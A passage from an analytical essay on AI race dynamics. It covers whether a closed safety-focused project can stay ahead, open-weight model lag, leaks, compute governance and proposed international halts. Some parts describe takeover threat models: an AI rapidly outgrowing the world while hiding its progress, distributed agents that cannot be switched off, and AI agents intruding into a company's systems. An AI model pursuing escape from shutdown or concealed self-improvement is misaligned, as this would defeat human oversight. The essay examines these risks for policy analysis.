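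In *Import AI 443*, Clark compared Moltbook to the Wright brothers' first flights. Earlier demonstrations had mostly involved tens or hundreds of agents, while this one had tens of thousands on the messy, real internet. He wondered what would happen once agents could pay one another or post paid tasks for humans. He also thought agents could use the site as a shared notebook, leaving information for later arrivals and coordinating on a large scale.

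The agents did show some ability to organise themselves. In *MoltNet*, Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026) followed 148,000 of them for a month and found that they responded strongly to social rewards, picked up the habits of particular communities and enforced them on others. A distributed project needs something like this to keep order without a manager.

Most of the early growth did not last. De Marzo, Marin and Garcia (2026), in *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, collected almost 4.2 million posts and 19.6 million comments from the site's first eight months. Only about 185,000 agents ever posted or commented. The number active each week peaked near 124,000 during the launch and then fell more than tenfold, and by October only a few tens of new agents became active each day. The security company Wiz found that about 17,000 people controlled the 1.5 million accounts registered at the time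 of its finding.

De Marzo and colleagues also found that discussions grew mostly through replies to the original post, with little increase in the length of reply chains. In threads with at least 25 comments, the longest chain was typically three comments long and rarely more than seven, so there was little of the long back-and-forth in which a group might work through a hard problem. Posts and votes don't measure useful work, and the agents may have learned things there that helped them elsewhere. *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026) points out that they also work as personal assistants and programmers, and likens the site to a forum where software developers swap advice. But swapping advice is far from building a better AI, and nothing in the site's activity figures suggests that its agents were catching up with a laboratory.

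The agents also depended on large developers for their intelligence. Clark noticed one post about how it felt to switch from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, a closed model, to Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Meta bought the site itself in March 2026, according to a Reuters report cited in *Form Without Function* (2026).

A closed laboratory could learn from Moltbook too. Clark suggested that somebody might select the posts that led to rich discussion or solved a real problem, and use them to train future systems. Anyone can read the posts, so the laboratory with the most computing power would probably benefit most. Outsiders have much less access to a closed laboratory's work, although they can learn something by training on its model's answers.

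### What only a distributed project can offer

Distributed AI may have an advantage where the owners of knowledge will not share it. Singh and colleagues point to patient records in hospitals, trial results in research laboratories and individuals' own health data. Privacy concerns and competition keep the owners from pooling this data. One remedy is federated learning. A coordinator sends a model to each hospital, which trains it on its own records and sends back only the changes to the parameters.

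Federated learning does not fully protect the data, because an attacker can sometimes reconstruct records from the model changes that participants share. Encryption would help, but Singh and colleagues say that secure calculation on data from many owners is still infeasible in practice. Selling the data is also difficult, because a buyer wants to inspect it before paying, and the seller knows that a buyer who has seen it can copy it.

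A closed company could also coordinate federated learning, or let a hospital use its finished model on records that never enter training. Friar mentions Boston Children's Hospital, where AI-assisted research helped specialists make more than 40 diagnoses in previously unsolved rare disease cases. The distributed project therefore has an advantage only with data owners who would trust a shared network but no single company. There may be many such owners, particularly in countries that do not want to depend on American or Chinese firms, but so far they have not supplied the data for a frontier model.

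Some programmers will work for free on a model that everyone can inspect, but not for a company that keeps the result. A closed project would have to pay for their skills, though it can usually afford to hire other people who have them.

Users of an open-weight model can also keep running it after its developer loses interest or goes bankrupt, which no closed service can guarantee. Clark thinks that once such models can support agents like Moltbook's, companies will no longer be able to control those agents by restricting access to their models. The agents would then spread wherever there were computers to run them. They could do so even if a closed project stayed well ahead of them in capability, and that project would have no way to switch them off.

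## Whether a closed project can keep its lead

A careful project helps only while it stays ahead, and care usually slows it down. Suppose, for illustration, that a project has a six-month lead and puts a fifth of its effort into safety, so it works at 80 per cent of its rivals' pace. Its rivals gain 0.2 months on it each month and catch up after 6 ÷ 0.2 = 30 months. In general, a project with a lead of L months that works at a fraction r of its rivals' pace stays ahead for L ÷ (1 − r) months.

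| Project's pace, compared with its rivals' | Months until they catch up | Full-time safety work it can do before then |
|---|---|---|
| 80 per cent | 30 | 6 months |
| 50 per cent | 12 | 6 months |
| Complete pause | 6 | 6 months |

The last column is the same in every row because a six-month lead gives the project time for six months of full-time safety work, however it spreads that work out. If making an AI safe takes two years of such work, the project needs either a two-year lead or rivals who also slow down.

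If the rivals also gain a tenth of a month each month by copying the project, its lead lasts only 20 months, during which it can do just four months of safety work. But the project could keep its lead if its own AI sped up its research. A project that works twice as fast as its rivals can spend 40 per cent of its effort on safety and still move 20 per cent faster than they do.

### Whether one project could outrun the world

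In late 2008, Yudkowsky and Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, debated whether an AI could pull ahead like this. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects their blog posts. "Foom" was their word for a sudden jump in one AI's abilities as it improves itself.

Yudkowsky compared self-improvement to a pile of uranium, in which each atom that splits can split others. If each improvement an AI makes to itself leads to 0.9 more on average, the process dies out after about ten improvements. If each leads to 1.1 more, the process keeps growing, and the fiftieth round alone contains more than 100. He thought an AI would pass the critical point by the time it could do AI theory as well as human researchers. Hanson took him to be predicting a rise from obscurity to world power within weeks. Yudkowsky replied that a 2 GHz processor can perform about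 10¹⁵ sequential steps in a week, and that his argument would still hold if the rise took two years.

Feedback of this kind could speed up a whole economy of AIs, so Yudkowsky also had to explain why one AI would get far ahead of the others. He argued that AIs would find it hard to share their improvements.

1. Different projects build their AIs on incompatible designs.
2. Each AI stores what it learns in its own internal form. Even two copies of one program that saw the same apple might form concepts that the other could not read directly.
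3. A new program can therefore relearn a subject from raw examples more easily than it can translate another program's knowledge.
4. Changes to one program's code do not fit another's. An AI clever enough to adapt them would already understand AI theory, so the jump would have begun.

Hanson answered with the history of Douglas Engelbart, an engineer who saw in 1962 that people could use computers to build better computer tools, and then use those tools to build even better ones. In 1968 his team demonstrated the mouse, video conferencing and hypertext. Few groups have had such a head start on such a general technology, but Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed. Hanson concluded that most tools need thousands of small insights, which accumulate across a large community of builders and users.

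He expected AI to develop in the same way. He distinguished between an AI's architecture (its few most important design features) and its content (the many smaller things it has learned), and he thought content mattered more. New technologies tend to start in many incompatible styles and settle on a standard once people find out what works. AI developers would therefore adopt common designs and trade content, and the whole industry would grow quickly together.

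Hanson also doubted that a few brilliant ideas could keep a closed project ahead. Twenty insights that each doubled a system's power would multiply it about a million times, which he thought was far too little. A system that began at the level of one person would need about 33 doublings to match ten billion people. Yudkowsky rejected this way of counting because he thought minds do not simply add up. He argued that four chimpanzees do not make a human, and that a thousand scientists who talk to one another are not equivalent to one scientist who has read and connected everything they know.

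*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* finds that Hanson's predictions matched later events slightly better overall. He was right about sharing between AI systems. Most leading models now use one design, the transformer, and an improvement to it can help with speech, images and text. Developers routinely reuse what one model has learned in another, and can sometimes merge two models adapted from the same original by averaging their parameters. Hanson was also closer on how much computing power AI would need. Yudkowsky guessed that a mind about as smart as a human's could probably run on a desktop computer from 2008, or perhaps even 1996, but the advances that began in 2012 came largely from running familiar methods on much more hardware.

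Yudkowsky did better on some other questions. He dismissed Cyc, a huge database of hand-written facts that Hanson admired, and he expected AI to arrive before computer emulations of human brains. He also doubted that AI would consist of many narrow specialists, each able to replace people at one job, and the leading models have turned out to be general.

Whether a closed project can keep its lead is still an open question, since no AI has yet improved itself fast enough to leave every rival behind. The question may be settled soon, because METR doubts that Anthropic's July models were still below the company's warning threshold for automated research.

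Hanson's better record supports the case for distributed AI less than one might expect, because a rich company can buy computing power and content in bulk. If AI depends mainly on those, a small project is unlikely to win with a secret idea, but several rich companies can stay far ahead of everyone else and close to one another.

### How a race wears away caution

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a mathematical model of how teams behave when they race to build the first powerful AI.

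1. Each of n teams has a capability c, a random number between 0 and μ.
2. Each team chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1.
3. The team with the highest score, c − s, builds the AI first.
4. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.
5. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − e. The number e measures enmity. At 0 the team does not mind who wins, and at 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

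Skill mostly decides the race if μ is large, but a team can gain a lot by taking risks if μ is small. Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, in which no team can do better by changing only its own safety level.

When teams know one another's capabilities, the most capable team wins, and its safety level equals its lead over the second team divided by e, up to a maximum of 1. If its lead is 0.3 and e is 0.5, it chooses a safety level of 0.6. The second team's expected payoff is then 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 if it lets the leader win. To win instead, it would have to cut its safety level below 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3, which would bring its expected payoff below 0.3, so it has no reason to try. With a lead of only 0.1, the leader's safety level would be 0.2, and the risk of disaster would rise from 40 to 80 per cent.

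The calculation is different when no team knows even its own capability. A team that cuts its safety level s by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning is worth s × e more to it than losing. But the team would have won one race in n anyway, and the cut makes disaster more likely in those races, for an expected loss of ε/n. The gain and loss balance when s = μ/(en), so the risk of disaster is 1 − μ/(en), or zero if μ is at least en.

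The formulas give these risks when μ is 1:

| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Enmity between teams always increases the risk, and adding teams usually does too. The exception is when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many competitors.

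More surprisingly, the safest case is the one in which teams don't know anyone's capabilities. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams may be better off hiding their capabilities when enmity is high, though they warn that secrecy makes it harder to build trust. Today's laboratories are probably closest to the last column, because they publish benchmark scores and can test one another's products.

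In the model, a closed project has good reason to protect its lead, because the leader can trade a larger lead directly for more safety. But real teams cannot choose an exact probability of disaster, and those that underestimate the danger will take more risk than the model predicts. The race in the model also ends when somebody builds the first AI, while commercial laboratories race from one AI system to the next.

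Reducing enmity between projects may be easier than increasing one project's lead. Hanson suggested that competing projects buy shares in one another, so that each would profit if another won. Armstrong and colleagues recommend joint projects and mergers, and mergers also reduce the number of teams.

### What openness takes from the leader

Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) considers what would happen if developers published their code and discoveries as they went. Everyone would have the same algorithms, so developers would differ mainly in computing power and data. More of them could work near the frontier, and the leader would have a shorter lead.

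Bostrom thought close competition would take away the leader's option to pause. If the last part of a safety system takes six months to design and test, and nobody can start on it until the rest of the AI works, a leader with a lead of less than six months would have to skip that work or let someone else go first. A larger group of close rivals is also more likely to include at least one team willing to proceed without safeguards.

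The other option is to accept a weaker AI. A safe version might run a hundred times slower than an unsafe one. A leader that is far enough ahead could use the slow version for a while, and spend the time making it faster or persuading other countries to agree to limits. In a close race, a leader that did this would lose its lead.

Large teams have a disproportionate advantage if every project has to make all the discoveries itself. Openness could also let a small team win by adding the last missing idea to what other projects have shared. Bostrom noted that sharing would not help small teams much if computing power turned out to be the main constraint, as it has been so far.

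He still wanted developers to share safety techniques and to be open about their goals and how they govern themselves. He thought outsiders might contribute more to safety than to capability, because a team can more easily fool itself about whether its AI is safe than about whether it works. He also considered early scientific openness fairly harmless, since most results would spread anyway before they mattered. A project could start open and close later, but then its early openness would not be a credible promise to share the benefits.

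According to *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI (2025)*, OpenAI and many other developers have kept their models' parameters and training procedures secret since GPT-3. Comparing these closed models with open-weight ones tests how much of a lead this secrecy has preserved.

### How far open-weight models trail

In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models were three months behind the best closed ones on an index that combines many benchmarks. Epoch AI's average for early 2026 was four months, and *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes the gap as having widened slightly.

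Other measures give a longer lag. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds a gap of four to six months on those with public questions, but eight to ten months on those with private ones. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident, so the private tests are probably the better guide. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the lag in cybersecurity abilities at six to seven months as of October 2026. *Blueprint for an AI-Enabled Particle Theory Community (2026)*, a plan for using AI in physics, mentions a common rule of thumb that open models lag by six months to a year, and describes them as less useful for general work in theoretical physics.

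Part of the disagreement comes from how people measure the lag. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) compares each open model with the first closed model to reach the same score. GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, scored 51 on a widely used index in June, 3.4 months after a closed model had reached that score. By then the best closed model, Claude Fable 5, scored 60. Nobody could tell from the 3.4-month lag how long open models would take to reach 60.

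In July, Moonshot announced Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters that seemed to bring open models closer to closed ones. It beat Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 benchmarks for which Moonshot published results, and Claude Fable 5 on 12, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026). Moonshot chose those benchmarks, so the counts probably overstate how good its model is.

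All these estimates compare models that the public can use. The leading companies hold back stronger ones, so their real lead over open-weight developers is longer. But a closed laboratory's nearest rival is usually another closed laboratory, and its lead over that rival may be much shorter. By the earlier arithmetic, even an eight-month lead over everyone would allow only eight months of full-time safety work. That would be enough for the six-month task in Bostrom's example but not for a research programme lasting several years.

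### What falling costs change

The cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen about 47 per cent a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, a report for Epoch AI, bases this estimate on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. If the trend continued, a job that costs $1 million today would cost about $77,000 in a year, $5,900 in two years and $455 in three.

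Some costs have fallen faster. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) gives the example of OpenAI's o3, which could score 75 per cent on a test of PhD-level science in January 2025 for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for about 0.04 cents a question.

These are the costs of running models, so they don't show that training a frontier model has become 13 times cheaper each year. Falling running costs shorten the time during which only rich organisations can afford to use an ability on a large scale, but they don't necessarily shorten the leader's head start. If the ability is dangerous, a project that reached it a year early might still have little time before many others could afford it.

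Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, sees falling prices as good news for closed companies because their newer models are more capable and cheaper to run at any given level of performance, so customers have less reason to switch to an older open model. *The Price of Progress* (2025) partly supports him, finding that prices fell slightly faster for closed models than for open-weight ones. Prices also fell fastest for the best performance, dropping 31-fold a year for the highest range of scores on one science test and only 1.7-fold for the lowest.

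Tabarrok's argument suggests that a closed company can keep the revenue that pays for its lead. The argument applies less to misuse, since someone planning an attack may care more about control than about price. A model months behind the frontier can still do serious harm. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM 5.3 could produce working attacks on the Firefox browser for roughly $1,000 each.

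### How leads leak

A closed project can lose ideas even if nobody steals them. Researchers like to publish because it helps their careers, and Bostrom noted that companies that want to hire the best people therefore have a reason to allow it. He also listed the movement of staff and interns among the important ways that ideas spread. An engineer who changes jobs cannot memorise billions of parameters, but can remember which experiments worked and which failed. A project that forbids publication and restricts its staff's later jobs may leak less, but it will probably find it harder to recruit.

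A rival can also learn from a model's answers. It sends the model many questions, records the replies and trains its own model to produce similar ones. At an illustrative price of $10 per million tokens, a million replies of 2,000 tokens each would cost $20,000. The rival gets examples of good work but doesn't learn how the developer trained the original model, and its copy may be weaker on unfamiliar problems. Because this method requires access to the model, a fully isolated project can prevent it, but a company with a billion users can only try to detect it.

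Theft of the parameters would be worse, because the thief could run the finished model immediately. In September 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who now forecasts AI progress, told the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez about conversations with security staff at leading companies. He said they believed China's government had probably penetrated their systems already and could take a model if it really wanted one. His account is second-hand and doesn't show that a model was stolen. According to the interview's introduction, stronger security might work but would slow the companies down. A project that adopted it would then lose part of its lead.

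Once a model's parameters are leaked or released, they can spread very quickly. In 2023, Meta tried to take down circulating copies of its Llama model, then released the parameters of Llama 2 to the public a few months later. *International AI Safety Report 2026 (2026)* explains that websites can remove such files, which deters casual users, but that developers cannot make everyone who has a copy install a fix.

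Leaks can involve more than a model. In a case from October 2026, police arrested an OpenAI engineer accused of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI employee arrested* (2026). The engineer pleaded not guilty, and OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had accessed its models' parameters.

In the other case, Cathedral, a security start-up, said that its AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems and reached salary records and internal messages. eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems* (2026) reports that Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion. Anthropic said the intrusion had exposed some customers' contact and account details, but no parameters, source code or conversations, and that Cathedral had overstated the risk.

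Neither company is known to have lost a model. But a rival could learn from executives' conversations or internal messages which line of research looks promising, when a model will be ready and how worried the company is about that model. According to the race model, knowing the last two might be enough to make the rival take more risks.

A project may also want to hide its progress. Hanson pointed out that if an AI took two years to outgrow the rest of the world and outsiders noticed after one, they would have a year to destroy it. Yudkowsky replied that keeping security for two years "may be difficult but is hardly unheard-of". His reply is reasonable for a small team with a few computers, but a frontier project now needs data centres, which are hard to hide.

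### The Chinese computing gap

Chips are much harder to copy than ideas, and a shortage of them may hold rivals back even when secrets leak. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026), Epoch AI estimated that one of China's largest AI data centres had only about 7 per cent of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. At that ratio, a training run that took Colossus 2 one month would take the Chinese site more than 14 months. China has plenty of energy, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best chips are less energy-efficient.

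Chinese developers have partly got round the shortage by renting Nvidia chips in other countries. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, mentions trade data suggesting that smugglers took about $3 billion of chips into China through Malaysia. He also summarises research that found China more exposed than the United States to disruptions in semiconductor supply.

New American rules threaten access to the rented chips. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites unnamed sources who say Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses that access entirely. This alone would lengthen the average lag, because a developer's newest model is three months old on average when it releases every six months, and six months old when it releases every year.

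So far, a large gap in computing power has led to a much smaller gap in performance. A developer with less hardware can still use published methods, rent chips abroad and learn from other companies' models. If governments and laboratories block these options, leads could grow from months to years.

Even if a chip shortage in China gave American laboratories a lead, they would gain it as a group. They buy chips from many of the same suppliers and hire from the same pool of engineers, so the shortage would not put the most careful of them ahead of the others.

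## Whether outsiders can be held back

A project that cannot stay ahead for long enough has to slow its rivals down. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimated that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If China paused too but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, they estimated that the next developer would probably catch up within a couple of years. Scher and his colleagues work at MIRI, the institute behind the original plan for Friendly AI. They want a halt that could last for decades, so it would have to bind countries that never agreed to it.

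### Why regulators count chips

Computing power is easier to control than ideas or data sets, which governments can do little about once people have copied them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a review of the field, gives three reasons. Large training runs need buildings and electricity that others can detect. Governments can deny advanced chips to particular buyers. And the size of a run can be measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), so a law can set a threshold above which its duties apply.

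Very few firms can make the chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced processors, and that the Dutch company ASML alone makes the lithography machines that print them. Three firms make the fast memory used with these processors. Inspectors at a handful of factories could therefore track nearly every new AI chip, and governments could halt production if the tracking failed. Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could build a secret factory for frontier chips today, because such factories are too large and complex.

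The chips already in use are a bigger problem. Koopmanschap and Barten note that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. They expect investigators could trace much of the rest, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for. Knowing who owns a chip doesn't reveal where it is, though. Epoch AI's catalogue of data centres covers sites with only 15 per cent of the chips, although Epoch AI looked only for the largest and most visible sites.

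### What the thresholds trigger

| Size of training run | Source of the threshold | What happens above it |
|---|---|---|
| 10²² FLOP | Scher and colleagues' proposed agreement | An international body must approve and monitor the run |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | Scher and colleagues' proposed agreement | Nobody may carry out the run |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | The European Union's AI Act, now law | The developer must assess and reduce systemic risks, and report serious incidents |
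| 10²⁶ FLOP | California's SB 53, now law | The developer must publish a report on the model and tell the state about critical safety incidents; large companies must also publish a safety plan |

The two laws regulate how developers handle risk, but they let anyone train a model of any size. They might give a careful project some information about its rivals, but no extra time. They also rely on developers to report on themselves. Ansari found that the European Union, the United Kingdom and the United States all lacked an independent technical way to check how much computation a developer had used.

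A fixed threshold also goes out of date. If it is meant to catch the most advanced models, it has to rise as frontier training runs grow. These runs have grown so quickly that some researchers want to raise the European threshold to 10²⁶ FLOP, which would keep its extra duties for the largest models. If a threshold is meant to catch a particular dangerous ability, it has to fall, because better methods let developers reach that ability with less computation. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the amount needed falls by a factor of three each year.

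This matters for the proposed ban because *Taking control* had already recommended the same threshold in 2023, with a moratorium above 10²⁴ FLOP. If the threefold trend held, a run of that size could produce by late 2025 what would have taken about 10²⁵ FLOP two years earlier. Scher and colleagues expect their threshold to need revision, and their draft lets the head of the agreement's technical body change it immediately in an emergency, for up to 30 days.

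### The proposed halt

The United States and China would lead the agreement, and each could veto the technical body's decisions. Members would have to place any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, in a monitored facility. At first, inspectors would have continuous physical access to the chips. People could keep using existing models and developing narrow systems such as self-driving cars. If a country outside the agreement tried to build superintelligence, members would start with diplomacy and sanctions and could escalate to other ways of disrupting the project.

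The limit of 16 H100s follows from the thresholds. An H100 running at 40 per cent of its rated speed, a reasonable figure for a large training run, performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. Sixteen of them would pass the monitoring threshold in about 18 days but would need five years to reach the banned size. Covenant-72B, which used 5 × 10²³ FLOP, would have been legal with approval. Each participant's eight B200 chips are equivalent to about 18 H100s, so each site would have needed monitoring even on its own. The draft also treats machines that work together over a network as one cluster, so its rules cover decentralised training, although inspectors would still have to find the machines.

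Scher and colleagues admit that their plan has serious drawbacks. It would mean giving up useful AI, ending the American lead and exposing sensitive information to inspectors, and some of the powers it creates could help an authoritarian government. They also accept that the political will for it doesn't exist. They think the alternative is worse, because they doubt that anyone will learn to make a superintelligence safe before somebody builds one.

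Their halt would not protect an isolated Friendly AI project, because it would stop that project too. They mention a cautious, globally monitored project only as part of the conditions for eventually lifting the ban. Other plans would let only one body build models above a set compute threshold from the start. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) describes Bilge's proposal for a joint laboratory. Only that laboratory could build models above 10²³ FLOP, and it would have to stop at 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP until adequate safety measures existed. Miotti and Wasil would give a similar body exclusive rights above 10²⁴ FLOP. Under either plan, Covenant-72B's successors would soon be illegal outside the laboratory.

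### What changes when training spreads out

These limits work best when a frontier training run happens in one large building with one owner. Kryś and colleagues examine what happens as training spreads across more sites and owners.

A developer could evade reporting rules by dividing a training run among several cloud companies, so that each saw only a part too small to report. Kryś and colleagues call this compute structuring, by analogy with splitting deposits to avoid bank reporting rules, and are unsure how likely anyone is to try it. Training methods that need less communication make it more practical. Cloud companies might detect it by verifying customers' identities and sharing information with one another, but Kryś and colleagues thought work on such checks was moving too slowly.

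Decentralised training could also spread capable models more widely. If companies stopped releasing open-weight models, volunteers might pool their machines to produce their own. Kryś and colleagues expect volunteers to do best at improving existing models, and a limit on new training runs would not remove those models from circulation.

Distribution also makes a run harder to notice and stop. Many small sites draw less attention than one large one. If no central body coordinates them and the authorities switch some machines off, nobody can order the rest to stop, and they can reorganise and continue. People who build decentralised AI recognise this "no off-switch" problem but have no clear solution. It is still mostly a problem for the future, because the runs so far have had organisers a regulator could contact.

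Kryś and colleagues nevertheless think that controls on chips will remain useful for the foreseeable future. Low-communication methods change where a developer can put its chips, but don't reduce the number it needs. Governments could also intervene through the hardware needed to run a powerful model for many users. Export controls could become more precise if they covered the networking equipment inside servers and the speed of chips' memory. Memory accounts for nearly half the cost of some advanced chips. Kryś and colleagues favour research on making society more resilient to abilities that spread anyway.

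Export controls, however, can only hold back rivals abroad, and a careful project's most reckless rival may be in its own country. Restraining that rival requires domestic law, and current laws don't limit the size of training runs.

### Mueller's objection

Milton Mueller, a scholar of internet governance, rejects the whole approach. In Ansari's account, he argues that AI computing is "just distributed computing", so governing it as a general capability would require total control of the world's distributed computing infrastructure, which he considers unrealistic at best. Ansari calls this the strongest sceptical position in the literature, and thinks that if distributed training keeps growing, frontier runs could become much harder to detect within a decade.

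Mueller is right that the hardware has no clear boundary. Ansari notes that power readings don't show whether a computer is training an AI or running a climate simulation or a financial model, and that software that distinguishes them with 95 per cent accuracy has been tested only where customers weren't trying to evade detection. A rule covering every computer that could contribute to an AI would apply to much of modern life.

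Supporters of compute governance want to control only the largest training runs, which need far more equipment than most people own. Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study compute governance, argued in Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare* that only about a dozen companies own data centres capable of supplying a frontier run, even one spread over several sites. Governments could track those companies' chip purchases, and the firms that rent out computing already know which customers use a lot of it.

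Part of this reply is now weaker. Heim and Pilz also expected a secret network of small data centres to need large fibre-optic cables, whose construction would reveal the network. Covenant-72B and later methods suggest that such a network can work with much less bandwidth. Transformer also warned that reinforcement learning would be easier to distribute, and INTELLECT-2 was later trained with distributed reinforcement learning. The point about ownership still holds, because a network with less bandwidth needs just as many chips.

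The two sides disagree less than they seem to about what would happen if ordinary computers became sufficient to develop advanced AI. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor home computers, and think it would be wrong to do so. They want to halt progress before ordinary computers are sufficient. Mueller's objection therefore describes a future in which their plan has failed, and the two sides disagree about how near that future is.

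### The American chip rule

The strongest current limits are American export controls, which have restricted sales of advanced chips to China since 2022. These controls left a large gap because they did not cover chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) describes a firm at the centre of this concern, Megaspeed of Singapore, which rents computing power to Chinese companies from data centres in South-East Asia. American officials also suspect it of diverting chips to China itself.

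A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to close the gap. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a supplier now needs a licence if it knows that a data centre will use its chips to provide "significant" computing power to companies based in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. The threshold for "significant" is 12 million units of total processing performance, or about 760 H100s at 15,824 units each. Data centres that are linked and work as one are counted together. Those that already serve such customers have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence.

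In 100 days, 760 H100s could perform about 2.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. This is five times the compute used to train Covenant-72B, but a quarter of the European threshold. Chinese companies can therefore still rent enough compute without a licence to train a substantial model, but not one close to the frontier.

The rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, though companies based in the United States are exempt if their suppliers file reports. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) notes that countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions. These strong measures show that a government can act quickly when it controls a scarce product, but their purpose is to preserve an American advantage. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (Bureau of Industry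 and Security, 2026) lists promoting American technology around the world and protecting national security as aims, and the rule does not limit what an American laboratory may build.

### Two calls without limits

International efforts in late 2026 were much broader but weaker. On 23 November António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, asked countries to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) covers the summit in Barbados where he spoke. He suggested that countries could start by agreeing on safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). None of these would by itself stop anyone from training a model. Guterres leaves office at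 the end of December, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), so somebody else will have to pursue the plan.

The summit also showed a conflict between safety and access. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, said every country should be able to build, test and use AI on its own terms, and participants proposed shared regional pools of chips for countries that have few. Goertzel raises a similar concern when he complains that a pause would be unfair to poorer countries. Inspectors could monitor regional pools, so the pools need not undermine a limit on the largest runs, but they would give more governments a reason to resist a threshold as low as 10²⁴ FLOP.

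On 9 November, two weeks before the summit, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that signatories promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents. The Call sets no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States and China, which would have to lead Scher's coalition, did not sign it, and neither did Google or Meta.

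In September, President Trump brought leading executives together to sign an agreement that relied mainly on self-regulation. The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026) describes an industry split over whether to slow down, with figures linked to Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX in favour and the heads of Nvidia and Meta against. Legislators in Britain and the United States also introduced bills in September to prohibit superintelligence, but no country has passed such a ban.

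### How small a run limits can reach

If the politics changed and major governments wanted to enforce a limit, they would have to control the chips they knew about, track new ones and find hidden ones. Koopmanschap and Barten think that finding hidden chips would fail first as the limit became lower. Satellites can usually identify a site with 10,000 H100s, which draws about 10 megawatts, by its cooling equipment. Sites look more like ordinary commercial buildings as they get smaller.

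The table combines their estimates with the earlier figure for an H100's speed. The last column starts from the largest data centres of late 2025, which had computing power equal to about 300,000 H100s, and assumes that the computation needed for a given ability keeps falling by a factor of three each year.

| Chips at the site, in H100s | Training possible in 100 days | Could other countries find it? | Years until it could match the largest site of 2025 |
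|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP | Probably, even if the owner tried to hide it | 1 |
| 10,000 | 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP | Usually, if the owner did not try to hide it | 3 |
| 1,000 | 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP | Seldom | 5 |
| 100 | 3 × 10²³ FLOP | Hardly ever | 7 |

On these figures, governments could plausibly enforce a limit on runs above about 10²⁶ FLOP. A run of that size in 100 days would take about 30,000 H100s. Few organisations own that many, and even fewer could hide them. To enforce a limit of 10²⁵ FLOP, governments would have to find groups of about 3,000 chips, and for 10²⁴ they would have to find groups of about 300. Satellites would be little help with either, so enforcement would depend on records of who had bought each chip, inspections and informants. The estimate of what satellites can find comes from one public study, and intelligence agencies may be able to do better.

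A large network of small sites would be harder to find than any row in the table suggests, but a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP would use 200 times as much compute as Covenant-72B's. Its organisers would have to obtain tens of thousands of advanced chips, and publicly recruiting the owners of that many chips would alert the authorities.

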